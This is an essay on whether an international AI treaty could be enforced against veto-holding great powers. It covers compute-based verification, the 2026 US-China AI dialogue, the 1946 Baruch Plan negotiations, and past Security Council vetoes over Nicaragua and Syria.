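# Enforcing an AI treaty against great powers that hold a veto

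## What does a veto protect a great power from?

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit how they build or use artificial intelligence, usually with some way for each side to check on the other. Any such treaty would need the United States and China, which have the world's strongest AI industries. Both are permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member body that can order sanctions or military force. Any permanent member (the other three are France, Russia and the United Kingdom) can block such an order by voting no. This is the best-known form of veto, the power of one state to block a collective decision, and it makes an AI treaty hardest to enforce against the two countries whose compliance matters most.

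### What a treaty would limit

Proposals for an AI treaty aim at the training of large models, at the chips that do the training, and at the finished models.

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, each of which is a FLOP. A treaty might forbid any run above, say, 10^25 FLOP. Chips differ in speed, so they also need a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, and a chip half as fast counts as half. People in the field use "compute" for both the work and the chips that do it.

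A limit in FLOP can be checked using a count of chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training, and a real run gets perhaps 40% of that. A cluster of 10,000 H100s therefore needs about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a cluster of 100,000 needs about three. An inspector who knows the size of a cluster and how long it has been running can work out the largest training run it could have completed. Without a chip count, inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on developers to report their compute use honestly.

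A compute violation is a breach involving chips or training runs. For example, the treaty requires states to declare their large data centres, but one state leaves out a site under a military base that holds 20,000 H100-equivalents. A model violation involves a finished model, such as when an intelligence agency keeps and uses a copy of a model that the treaty required every party to delete.

### Why the Security Council cannot punish a permanent member

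The Council has strong powers against most states. Under Article 39 of the Charter of the United Nations, it determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then call for provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse (Article 40), order members to interrupt trade, transport and communications with the target (Article 41), and use armed force if it considers those steps inadequate (Article 42). Under Article 25, all members agree to carry out its decisions, so an embargo binds the target's trading partners even if they oppose it. The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so nothing in the text would stop the Council from applying the phrase to a forbidden training run.

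The obstacle is Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which requires nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", for any decision beyond procedure. By long practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision. But if fourteen members vote to sanction China and China votes against, the resolution fails.

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and Article 52(3). On paper, the Security Council could therefore investigate a permanent member over its objection, if the matter counted as a dispute to which that state was a party. Penalties fall under Chapter VII, where the accused state can still vote and so can veto them.

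The other routes in the Charter mostly lead back to the same table:

- A state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice may, under Article 94(2), ask the Council to enforce the judgment. The Council decides by the same vote.
- The General Assembly can suspend or expel a member, but only on the Council's recommendation (Articles 5 and 6).
- Regional organisations may take no enforcement action without the Council's authorisation (Article 53).
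- The Assembly can make recommendations on its own, and must refer to the Council any question that calls for action (Article 11).

Article 51 is the real exception, because it preserves a right of self-defence, alone or with allies, that a state can use without anyone's vote. This right applies only if "an armed attack occurs", and a secret data centre is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading.

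The other members cannot vote the veto away. An amendment to the UN Charter under Article 108 needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of all members, including every permanent member. Changes proposed by a general review conference under Article 109 need the same ratification. If one permanent member refused, the veto would remain even if the other 192 members ratified its removal. A separate AI treaty could not change Article 27 either, and Charter obligations prevail over conflicting treaty obligations (Article 103). The parties to an AI treaty could create their own body with a different voting rule, and drafts of such treaties differ on what that rule should be.

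A veto in the Security Council protects a great power from sanctions that all UN members would be legally required to join. This protection matters a great deal, because a great power can usually find enough willing trading partners to live with sanctions from some of its rivals. But governments could still act on their own. An American veto would not prevent China from cutting off mineral exports to the United States, or other governments from adopting sanctions.

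### Three kinds of veto

A great power can stop a collective decision with its vote in a council. It can also refuse to take part, by declining to sign, keeping inspectors out, withholding data or money, or withdrawing. The council vote is probably not the most important of these for an AI treaty.

A great power can refuse international rules on AI without a written veto, as two votes in November 2025 show. They took place in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none can block a resolution. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the first resolution, on military AI, passed by 166 votes to 5, and the second, on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against both, although it had supported a text similar to the first a year before. Its delegation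 warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The resolutions were mild and non-binding, so they were easy to refuse, and walking out of a treaty in force would have more serious consequences. Still, the majority had no way to make the United States cooperate.

The remaining kind of veto is the power to retaliate against other states for carrying out a decision they were free to make. The United States and China have both used this power against each other through trade. According to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), their last tariff fight briefly pushed duties above 100%, before a truce capped US tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20%. China's leverage comes from rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals, which makers of cars and advanced semiconductors need. The truce balanced the two threats, with the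 tariff terms and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls both set to expire on 10 November 2026.

Chips are the American counterpart. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can license is the second-tier H200, and in mid-November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict access further, including to chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also mentioned a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, as China tries to build its own chips. If that continues, the threat to withhold chips will lose force. Nuclear arms also limit how hard anyone can press either country.

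Suppose a treaty took away the accused state's vote, as the United States demanded in 1946 for its plan to control atomic energy. The other parties could then vote fourteen to nothing that China or the United States was guilty of hiding a computing cluster. The guilty state could still bar the inspectors, announce its withdrawal, and threaten the exports of any country that applied the penalty. Abolishing the written veto would put on record who was in the right and might make some governments more willing to act, but it would not by itself shut down the cluster.

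Vetoes, refusal and retaliation differ in how much they hurt the state that uses them. Voting no in a council does it almost no harm beyond embarrassment. A violator that withdraws loses whatever the treaty was giving it, above all the limits on its rival, and a trade war hurts the side that starts it. A treaty cannot abolish refusal and retaliation, but its drafters can try to make them more damaging to the state that uses them. The injured party can use both as well. If one great power cheats, the other can stop complying or restrict exports without a council's permission.

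### What the United States and China have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, the two governments have a channel for talking about AI, but no treaty that limits it and no penalties.

The talks go back to May, when US President Donald Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In September Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. China has long wanted to reopen those controls, and they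 are the obvious thing for the United States to offer or withhold in a bargain over AI limits, so their exclusion suggests that the talks were far from such a bargain.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced two commitments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers that term to AI), to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two commitments but used "AI" instead of "SI". Neither is a limit, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would have to give the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China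 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The Xinhua account mentions neither military AI nor any AI agreement. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in the same city, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. At the end of the month, Udinmwen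 noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how human control would work.

An understanding like this is nearly impossible to enforce, with or without a veto. There is no shared text, so neither side could show a third party that the other had broken it. The next chance to write something down is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, but they will also need time to discuss unresolved tariff issues.

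### Five tests for any penalty

A way of enforcing an AI treaty against a great power has to hold up under five questions.

1. *Can the violator block the decision?* This covers refusal as well as voting. A rule that denies the accused state a vote but lets it choose whether to admit the inspectors has left it a veto over the evidence.

2. *Will others carry out the penalty?* Governments that depend on Chinese minerals or American chips have reasons to look away, and the violator will supply more.

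3. *Does the penalty cost more than cheating gains?* Call the gain from cheating G, the cost of the penalty C, and the chance that the penalty really falls p. Deterrence needs p × C > G. A veto works on p: at a one-in-four chance, the penalty must cost more than four times the gain, and at zero no penalty is large enough. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power will put G very high.

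4. *Does it come in time?* The yardstick is breakout time, the time between the start of open cheating and the point at which the cheater has what the treaty was meant to prevent. At the rates given above, 100,000 H100s pass 10^25 FLOP in three days and 10^26 in a month. Sanctions that take half a year to hurt would punish such a run without preventing it.

5. *What if the accusation is false?* Take some invented but not absurd numbers. Of 1,000 data centres, 20 are cheating; monitoring catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest sites. That yields 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A penalty that struck at every alarm would hit innocent sites almost three times out of four, and a state looking for an excuse to quit the treaty would have plenty to choose from. An honest great power has this reason to want a veto too, and it will be reluctant to give one up until somebody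 shows it what would protect it instead.

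## Was the veto what stopped the 1946 plan to control atomic energy?

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs under a treaty whose violators could not veto their own punishment. The Soviet Union refused, and by the time the talks ended three years later, both countries had the bomb. The veto took up much of the argument and probably made compromise harder, but Stalin had other reasons to refuse, and at least one of them would have held under any voting rule. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have taken from nuclear history, notes that they tend to draw cautionary lessons from this failure. However, the failure does not show that a great power would reject an AI treaty just to keep its veto.

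### Warning without punishment

The talks took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its twelve members were the states then on the Security Council plus Canada. The commission answered to the Council on security matters, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces that arrangement to a Soviet initiative.

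To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, who asked a board of technical consultants for help. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, led the board. Its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report came out in March 1946.

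The consultants did not trust a bare promise to renounce the bomb, and the text in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* shows that they did not trust inspectors to police one either. Inspection was difficult because the early steps towards a power station and a bomb are the same: mining uranium, refining it and making nuclear fuel. An inspector in a national uranium plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do next.

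They proposed to get round this by taking the dangerous steps away from governments altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the mines, the refineries and the plants that made nuclear fuel. Countries could keep laboratories and power stations under licence, and run them on "denatured" material that supposedly could not be used in a bomb. An inspector who found a national uranium plant would not have to judge what it was for, because having the plant at all would be a violation.

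The report contained nothing about what should happen to a violator. Wu writes that James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of Acheson's committee, had told the consultants that sanctions were the Security Council's business, and that one consultant thought it presumptuous for technical people to comment on them. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, gives a different but compatible reason: the Americans did not want terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union.

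In private the group had some idea of what would follow a violation. One member imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and seize a plant. He would need about a year to produce a bomb. The other member countries, having received no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, would go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant before he could finish.

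The design also relied on spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles across countries, so that if one state seized those on its soil, others could take over the ones on theirs. In the Atomic Archive text, the consultants call a seizure "a clear signal of warlike intent" and expect other nations to respond "either alone or in concert". This response requires no vote, so the violator could not veto it. But each injured state would have to decide for itself whether to start a war or build its own bombs. The Ruritania example made that decision look easier than it was. The Soviet Union had kept much of its wartime army, and a conventional war to recover a plant near the Urals would have been a third world war.

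Part of the year's warning also depended on a kind of denaturing that the consultants wrongly thought was technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these talks for lessons about AI.

An AI version of the plan would put the largest data centres under an international operator and spread them between countries. Soldiers taking over a site would be as conspicuous as in the Ruritania example, but for a large cluster other countries would have days or weeks of warning instead of a year.

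### Baruch adds penalties

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the American plan. Baruch kept much of the report's structure, though he left more of the mining and refining to private firms. His main addition was punishment. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has the text of his speech to the Commission on 14 June, in which he named five offences:

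1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. illegally possessing or separating material fit for a bomb;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or against its terms.

These are triggers, the term used in later treaties for events that a treaty names as enough to start a penalty. The occupation of a reactor by soldiers is easier to establish than "wilful interference", which requires judging a government's intentions. A government that keeps inspectors waiting at a gate for three days can always say that paperwork caused the delay.

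Baruch left the penalties open. He said they could be as serious as the nations wished and should be as immediate and certain as possible. He also proposed punishing individuals, on the principles that the four victorious powers were then applying in the trial of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

The Soviet draft treaty of the following week made violation a crime against humanity, which sounds similar, but left the penalties to each country's own law. Soviet physicists who broke the treaty on Stalin's orders would have been tried in courts he controlled. Under Baruch's version, the difficulty would have been arresting the defendants. The Nuremberg court had its defendants in custody because Germany had lost the war. A foreign court with no army behind it could reach the scientists and officials of an undefeated great power only when they travelled or defected. Personal liability might still have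 given a few of them a reason to refuse the work.

Baruch then told the Commission that there must be no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that other countries might have little warning of a violation. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but once the Authority had built plants around the world, a state that seized one might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. In private, Baruch estimated the warning time at three months to a year, and Wu could not establish where he got the lower figure.

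These numbers do not really support his conclusion. The Security Council can vote in an afternoon, and a year is a long time even for a slow alliance. A veto is dangerous because it blocks a decision however much time remains. The need for speed is a better argument for settling the penalty in advance, so that governments do not start bargaining over it when the soldiers are already inside the plant.

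Baruch's rule would still have required a vote before a violator was punished. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he wanted a simple majority to decide. In a later memorandum, the American delegation proposed that the Council determine the response to serious violations without a veto and treat lesser ones as procedural matters, to which the veto never applied. A government that wanted to avoid a war with the Soviet Union could still have voted no or found the evidence unconvincing.

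The rule's legal basis was also weak. The Americans argued that it left the UN Charter intact, because states would accept it freely and only for atomic energy. But a side treaty cannot amend Article 27. At most, a permanent member could promise in the treaty never to veto a resolution on an atomic violation. If it violated the treaty and then used its veto anyway, it would break that promise too, but the resolution would still fail.

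The memorandum did contain a way around the Security Council. The treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" in Article 51 of the UN Charter to cover certain preparations for an atomic attack, so that states could respond in self-defence without seeking permission.

### The quarrel among the Americans

Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups met Baruch's team before the speech and unanimously opposed the penalties. They apparently thought no such scheme could work in the political conditions of 1946. Baruch's team replied that without penalties the plan was only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but said nobody could have absolute security. Baruch thought the American public should know how little the warning amounted to.

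Lilienthal's side wanted other countries to be warned in time, and trusted them to act in their own interest once they were. Baruch wanted them to commit themselves beforehand. He also consulted the military chiefs, but their views played no part in the decision. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would work or be acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz of the air force liked the idea. Truman sided with Baruch.

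Wu suggests that Baruch had a personal motive for seeking strict penalties. He had wanted to negotiate a treaty covering all weapons, Byrnes had refused, and the penalties may have been a consolation. This is hard to prove, and growing American suspicion of the Soviet Union explains much of the same behaviour.

The demand also reversed the American position. When the great powers drafted the Charter, the United States had supported the veto, because the administration would not let other countries order American troops into action and did not expect Congress to allow it. Baruch's rule would have removed the American veto over atomic penalties along with the Soviet one. The United States gave up little by offering this in 1946, since it could expect to win the votes. It could not expect that now, having lost General Assembly committee votes on military AI by wide margins in November 2025.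 China would also have doubts about whichever states filled the other seats.

Some officials still thought Baruch had raised enforcement too early. Two weeks after the speech, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* (1946) advised Acheson that the Commission should stick to the question of what an international authority would do, and that it was unwise "even to branch out to the enforcement problem now".

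In November two of Baruch's staff discussed with Acheson how to report the state of the talks. According to *Memorandum of Conversation* (Lindsay, 1946), Acheson wanted an interim document, and the aides suggested one that all twelve members could accept. It would set out the agreed points, the American principles, and the Soviet and Polish position together, so that the Russians would not have to reject the American proposals in public and might find it easier to change their minds later. On 5 December Baruch put forward recommendations that included the ban on the veto, and pressed for a vote by the end of the year.

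### Gromyko's answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had presented his own plan on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would work on preventing military use. At this stage he was careful about the veto. The Australian delegation reported in a cable home, *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, that he had stressed unanimity without dealing explicitly with the veto, and that the second committee would even devise "a system of sanctions".

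In July, Gromyko told the other delegates that undermining the unanimity of the permanent members would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal". Unanimity rested on the idea that the United Nations could keep the peace only while the great powers acted together, and that no majority could coerce one of them without a major war. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who later wrote a history of the negotiations, thought Baruch's proposal looked to Moscow like an attack on the basis of the whole postwar settlement. Gromyko also argued that the proposal contradicted the Charter. He was plainly right on the narrow point that the Charter gave the Soviet Union a vote on penalties.

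Moscow also worried that, without the veto, the United States and its friends would outvote it and decide whether the Soviet Union had cheated and what to do about it. The Security Council then had eleven seats, and seven votes carried a decision if no permanent member objected. In the Commission, the Soviet Union could count on Poland's vote. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicting in 1946 that any international control body would be "in reality, probably… American".

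The problem of false accusation is hardest here, because an honest state facing a permanent hostile majority has good reason to keep its veto. In late December, Baruch declared that only would-be violators wanted a veto. Gromyko called such statements "light-minded", according to a New York Herald Tribune dispatch (Kihss, 1946). Gromyko had the stronger argument logically, even though his government was racing to build a bomb at the time.

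Soviet leaders did make some concessions. In October Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet side appeared to oppose all verification, which weakened its position. In early November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, proposed calling for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed on 9 November in *Stalin telegram to Molotov* (1946). He wrote that control of the atomic ban "may and should be permanent", but that inspections of ordinary disarmament should end once the arms were gone, because after that they were "not favourable for us".

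On 30 December Gromyko told the Commission it was "indisputable" that inspection bodies should work by their own rules, with majority decisions "in appropriate cases". Molotov had already accepted this in the General Assembly. If the words meant what they seemed to, the Soviet Union was giving up its veto over daily evidence-gathering but keeping it over punishment.

That is fairly close to Lilienthal's idea of a system that warns and leaves the response to others. It would not have been enough for a deal, because the Soviet plan did not put mines and fuel plants in international hands, and "appropriate cases" could have covered very little. Wu, following Bechhoefer, regrets that the Americans never explored the phrase. Both date the missed opportunity to 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed the phrase as an amendment, but Gromyko had used almost the same words before the December vote.

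### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Commission adopted its first report that afternoon by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority recommended a single treaty that would outlaw national atomic weapons, create the control agency, specify the violations and deny any wilful violator the protection of a veto. The agency would report serious violations to the parties, the General Assembly and the Security Council. A grave violation might also trigger the right of self-defence, so the final text kept the American idea of a response outside the Council.

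Kihss described the veto over punishment as the only major point of divergence. Other delegations had tried to get around this disagreement with wording that avoided the word "veto". The Dutch delegate suggested voting separately on the veto clauses to show how much the delegations agreed on, but then dropped the idea.

The Security Council discussed the report early in 1947 and sent the matter back to the Commission in March. A second report, in September 1947, did not lead to agreement either, and in a third, in May 1948, the negotiators admitted a stalemate. On 22 June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution that would have approved the majority's plan. The General Assembly asked for more talks, but these stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

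The Soviet Union did veto the plan in the Security Council in June 1948, and the historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, gives that veto as the reason the plan was not adopted. But Council approval would not have put the plan into force against the Soviet Union, because the plan needed a treaty and no Council vote could make Stalin sign one. He could have refused just as effectively without a veto, by not signing. The important question is whether he would have signed if Baruch had dropped the demand about the veto.

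### Would Stalin have signed without the veto clause?

The argument that the veto stopped the plan rests on Gromyko's concession about inspections and the wide agreement that Kihss reported. That argument is weak because some of the agreement covered only the contents of a future treaty. The two sides were still far apart on the order in which they would disarm and open up.

Baruch offered to have the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the control system, including its punishments, was working. Gromyko wanted bombs banned and destroyed at the start. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Even the milder Acheson-Lilienthal report reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the bomb plants would still be on American soil.

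Baruch's plan was also to take effect in stages, beginning with a survey of uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union would have to disclose its resources early, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Russians' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their science and of their ores, and that Washington was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to go ahead. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Soviet newspaper Pravda concentrated on the stages and asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of them.

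The negotiators never closed that gap. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed adding the "destruction" of weapons to the report. The Americans replied that control of the nuclear fuel inside the weapons was what mattered, and the two sides could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The 1948 report's passage on stages repeats the 1946 passage word for word.

Soviet secrecy would have been an obstacle under any voting rule. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed where the Soviet atomic plants were, and Stalin had reason to fear that the Americans would use this information to attack them. Zaidi and Dafoe collect American calls for preventive war from these years. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan.

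Stalin did approve permanent inspection in principle in the November telegrams, which complicates this account. Holloway does not take the telegrams as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Stalin also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their atomic monopoly, so he needed a respectable alternative to the Baruch Plan. Approving the words "special inspection bodies" did not commit him to anything until someone defined where the inspectors could go.

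Stalin also wanted his own bomb, and had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945, five months before the Commission existed. Forty years later, as Holloway reports in the Wilson Center article, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have gone on building a bomb whatever the talks produced, and that Stalin expected Truman to keep the American ones. Gromyko was describing another man's thinking from memory, but his account fits what Stalin did. Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the strongest of the rival explanations because it explains a refusal under almost any voting rule.

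Gromyko may have been right about Truman too. By January 1947 the United States had sent so many soldiers home that, in Bechhoefer's view, Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the country "naked". Officials who expected to keep the atomic monopoly for years saw little urgency. Zaidi and Dafoe think the administration had given up hope of a deal by mid-1946 and carried on for propaganda, as did the Soviet side. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Their list of changes that might have led to agreement includes Stalin's death in 1945, rough military parity and less conflict over Europe and Asia, but not dropping the veto clause.

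They admit that this is a single case and that they rely mostly on American history, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. A plan without the clause removing the veto might have drawn Moscow into serious bargaining over inspection. The clause clearly gave Gromyko a respectable ground for refusal, because he could defend the Charter instead of explaining why foreigners should not see Soviet uranium mines. Bechhoefer said Baruch had let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Baruch had also told Americans so often that the clause was essential that he had little room to retreat.

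Neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on AI like the American monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946, so an AI treaty would start from a more even position. Parity makes it easier to find a bargain in which both sides give up the same thing at the same time. Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences that make AI harder to control. Outsiders can detect nuclear tests, and nuclear materials are easier to control without disrupting much industry. A state also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can certainly strike back after an attack, while more AI has no obvious point at which it stops being useful.

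### What could a vote have done to a cheat?

Critics told Baruch in 1946 that his fight over the veto was pointless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would also break down, and the veto would hardly matter. Wallace added in September that after a violation the other parties would be free to take whatever action they thought necessary, up to war. A government that had expelled the inspectors and started building bombs would not accept punishment just because it could no longer veto it.

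Lippmann and Wallace's argument that the veto mattered little is hard to rebut if the penalty is war. A Security Council vote would do little to change whether countries were willing to fight the Soviet Union over a uranium plant. The argument is less convincing for an embargo, which works only if third countries join. A Council decision would have legally required all of them to join, and a veto would have left them free to keep trading. Lippmann and Wallace were arguing about atomic bombs and had little reason to discuss trade. In a dispute over AI chips, it would matter a good deal whether the other countries that make the chips, or the machines for making them, had a legal duty to stop selling.

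The years from 1945 to 1949 are a rough test of how much enforcement the veto was preventing. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world, the Soviet Union was building its own, and several American generals favoured using force to stop it. The test is rough because the Soviet Union had broken no treaty, and a proven violation might have changed public opinion. But Zaidi and Dafoe explain American restraint mainly by other things. The public was tired of war, and officials thought the Soviet bomb was many years away. An attack would probably have brought the Soviet army into western Europe. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where to drop them. A Security Council vote would not have given them targets, but inspectors could have, which was one more reason for Stalin to keep inspectors out.

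## What happens when a permanent member or its ally breaks the rules?

The atomic energy treaty never came into force, so the Security Council never had to deal with a great power that had broken it. The nearest evidence comes from four cases since 1986 in which a permanent member used its veto to protect itself or a friendly government after a violation of other rules. Each time the Council failed to act, and twice the veto also closed down the team collecting the evidence. The veto did much less to stop courts, the General Assembly, other treaty bodies and individual governments from acting.

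### Nicaragua: a judgment nobody would enforce

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua, and helped to mine Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued in April 1984. The International Court of Justice ordered the United States in May to stop the mining, and decided in November that it had jurisdiction, according to the court's overview of the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. Two months later the United States announced that it would take no further part, but the court continued the case. On 27 June 1986 the judges found that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in another state's affairs, and that it must stop and pay compensation.

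Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1986) records the vote of 31 July as eleven in favour, one against and three abstentions. The draft called for full compliance but contained no penalty, so there was a fair argument that the United States, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained under Article 27(3). It voted against the draft anyway, and the Council's president declared that the draft had failed.

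France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstained. The British abstention is the most revealing, because Britain was then the only permanent member that accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Its ambassador praised the court at length but did not support the call to obey it, saying that the draft treated Central America's troubles as a dispute between two countries.

In October Nicaragua tried again, invoking Article 94, the Charter's provision on enforcing judgments. The vote count was the same, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1986). The Thai delegate pointed out a problem that would exist even without the veto. Before the Council can enforce a judgment, it has to decide that a state has failed to obey it, and fifteen diplomats are badly placed to answer that legal question. He thought this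 might be why nobody had used the article before. Ghana, which had voted for the draft, regretted the American veto but accepted that it was legitimate.

On 3 November the General Assembly voted 94 to 3 for the resolution *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), which called for "full and immediate compliance". By then another $100 million in American aid to the contras had become law. The United States never paid the compensation Nicaragua claimed in 1988, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after its voters had replaced the Sandinistas with a government friendlier to Washington.

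Nicaragua v. United States shows that a court can rule against a great power that refuses to appear. Congress had publicly debated and funded the contras, which helped the judges. A court would have much less evidence against a government that hid a training run. The case does not show what a binding embargo might have done, because nobody proposed sanctions.

### Syria: a promised penalty that needed another vote

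Russia was willing to use its veto to protect Syria, which had none. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and give up its stockpile.

On 27 September 2013, all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 2118, which made the scheduled destruction of Syria's chemical weapons binding (United Nations, *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons*, 2013). In paragraph 21, the Council "decides" to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria fails to comply or if anyone in Syria uses chemical weapons, which looks like an automatic penalty with clear triggers.

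The United States and Russia negotiated the 2013 resolution requiring Syria to give up its chemical weapons, but they disagreed about its meaning within minutes of the vote. At the UN Security Council's *7038th meeting* (2013), US Secretary of State John Kerry said that if Syria did not comply, "the Council will impose measures". Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that the text did not allow "any automatic use of coercive measures" and that violations would have to be "100 per cent proved". Lavrov had the better legal argument, because the Council had not specified any measures. It would have to choose them in a new resolution, which Russia could veto.

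The agreement still achieved a lot. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. This happened partly because the United States had threatened air strikes, which did not need a Security Council vote. But Syria had kept part of its programme, and the chemical attacks continued.

In 2015 the Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, to identify the attackers. By late 2016 the team had found Syrian forces responsible for three attacks, so the condition in paragraph 21 was met on any ordinary reading. On 28 February 2017 the Council voted on sanctions. The draft would have banned arms sales to Syria, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council vetoes undermine accountability for chemical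 weapons use in Syria*. It also named 21 people, companies and organisations as targets. The United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution* gives the result as nine in favour, three against and three abstentions. Nine votes were just enough to adopt the draft, but Russia and China vetoed it by voting against.

This veto probably mattered more than the American ones over Nicaragua. Western governments already had sanctions on Syria, but a Council decision would also have bound the countries still supplying it, above all Russia and Iran.

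Russia then blocked the renewal of the investigators' mandate, which was due to expire in mid-November 2017. It vetoed a first extension on 24 October, while they were still examining an April sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Two days later they reported that Syria was responsible. Russia objected to their methods, particularly that they had not collected their own evidence at the site, and vetoed two more extensions on 16 and 17 November. The second of these would have lasted only 30 days and had twelve votes in favour. Because the mandate would expire unless the Security Council renewed it, Russia could end the team's work with its veto alone.

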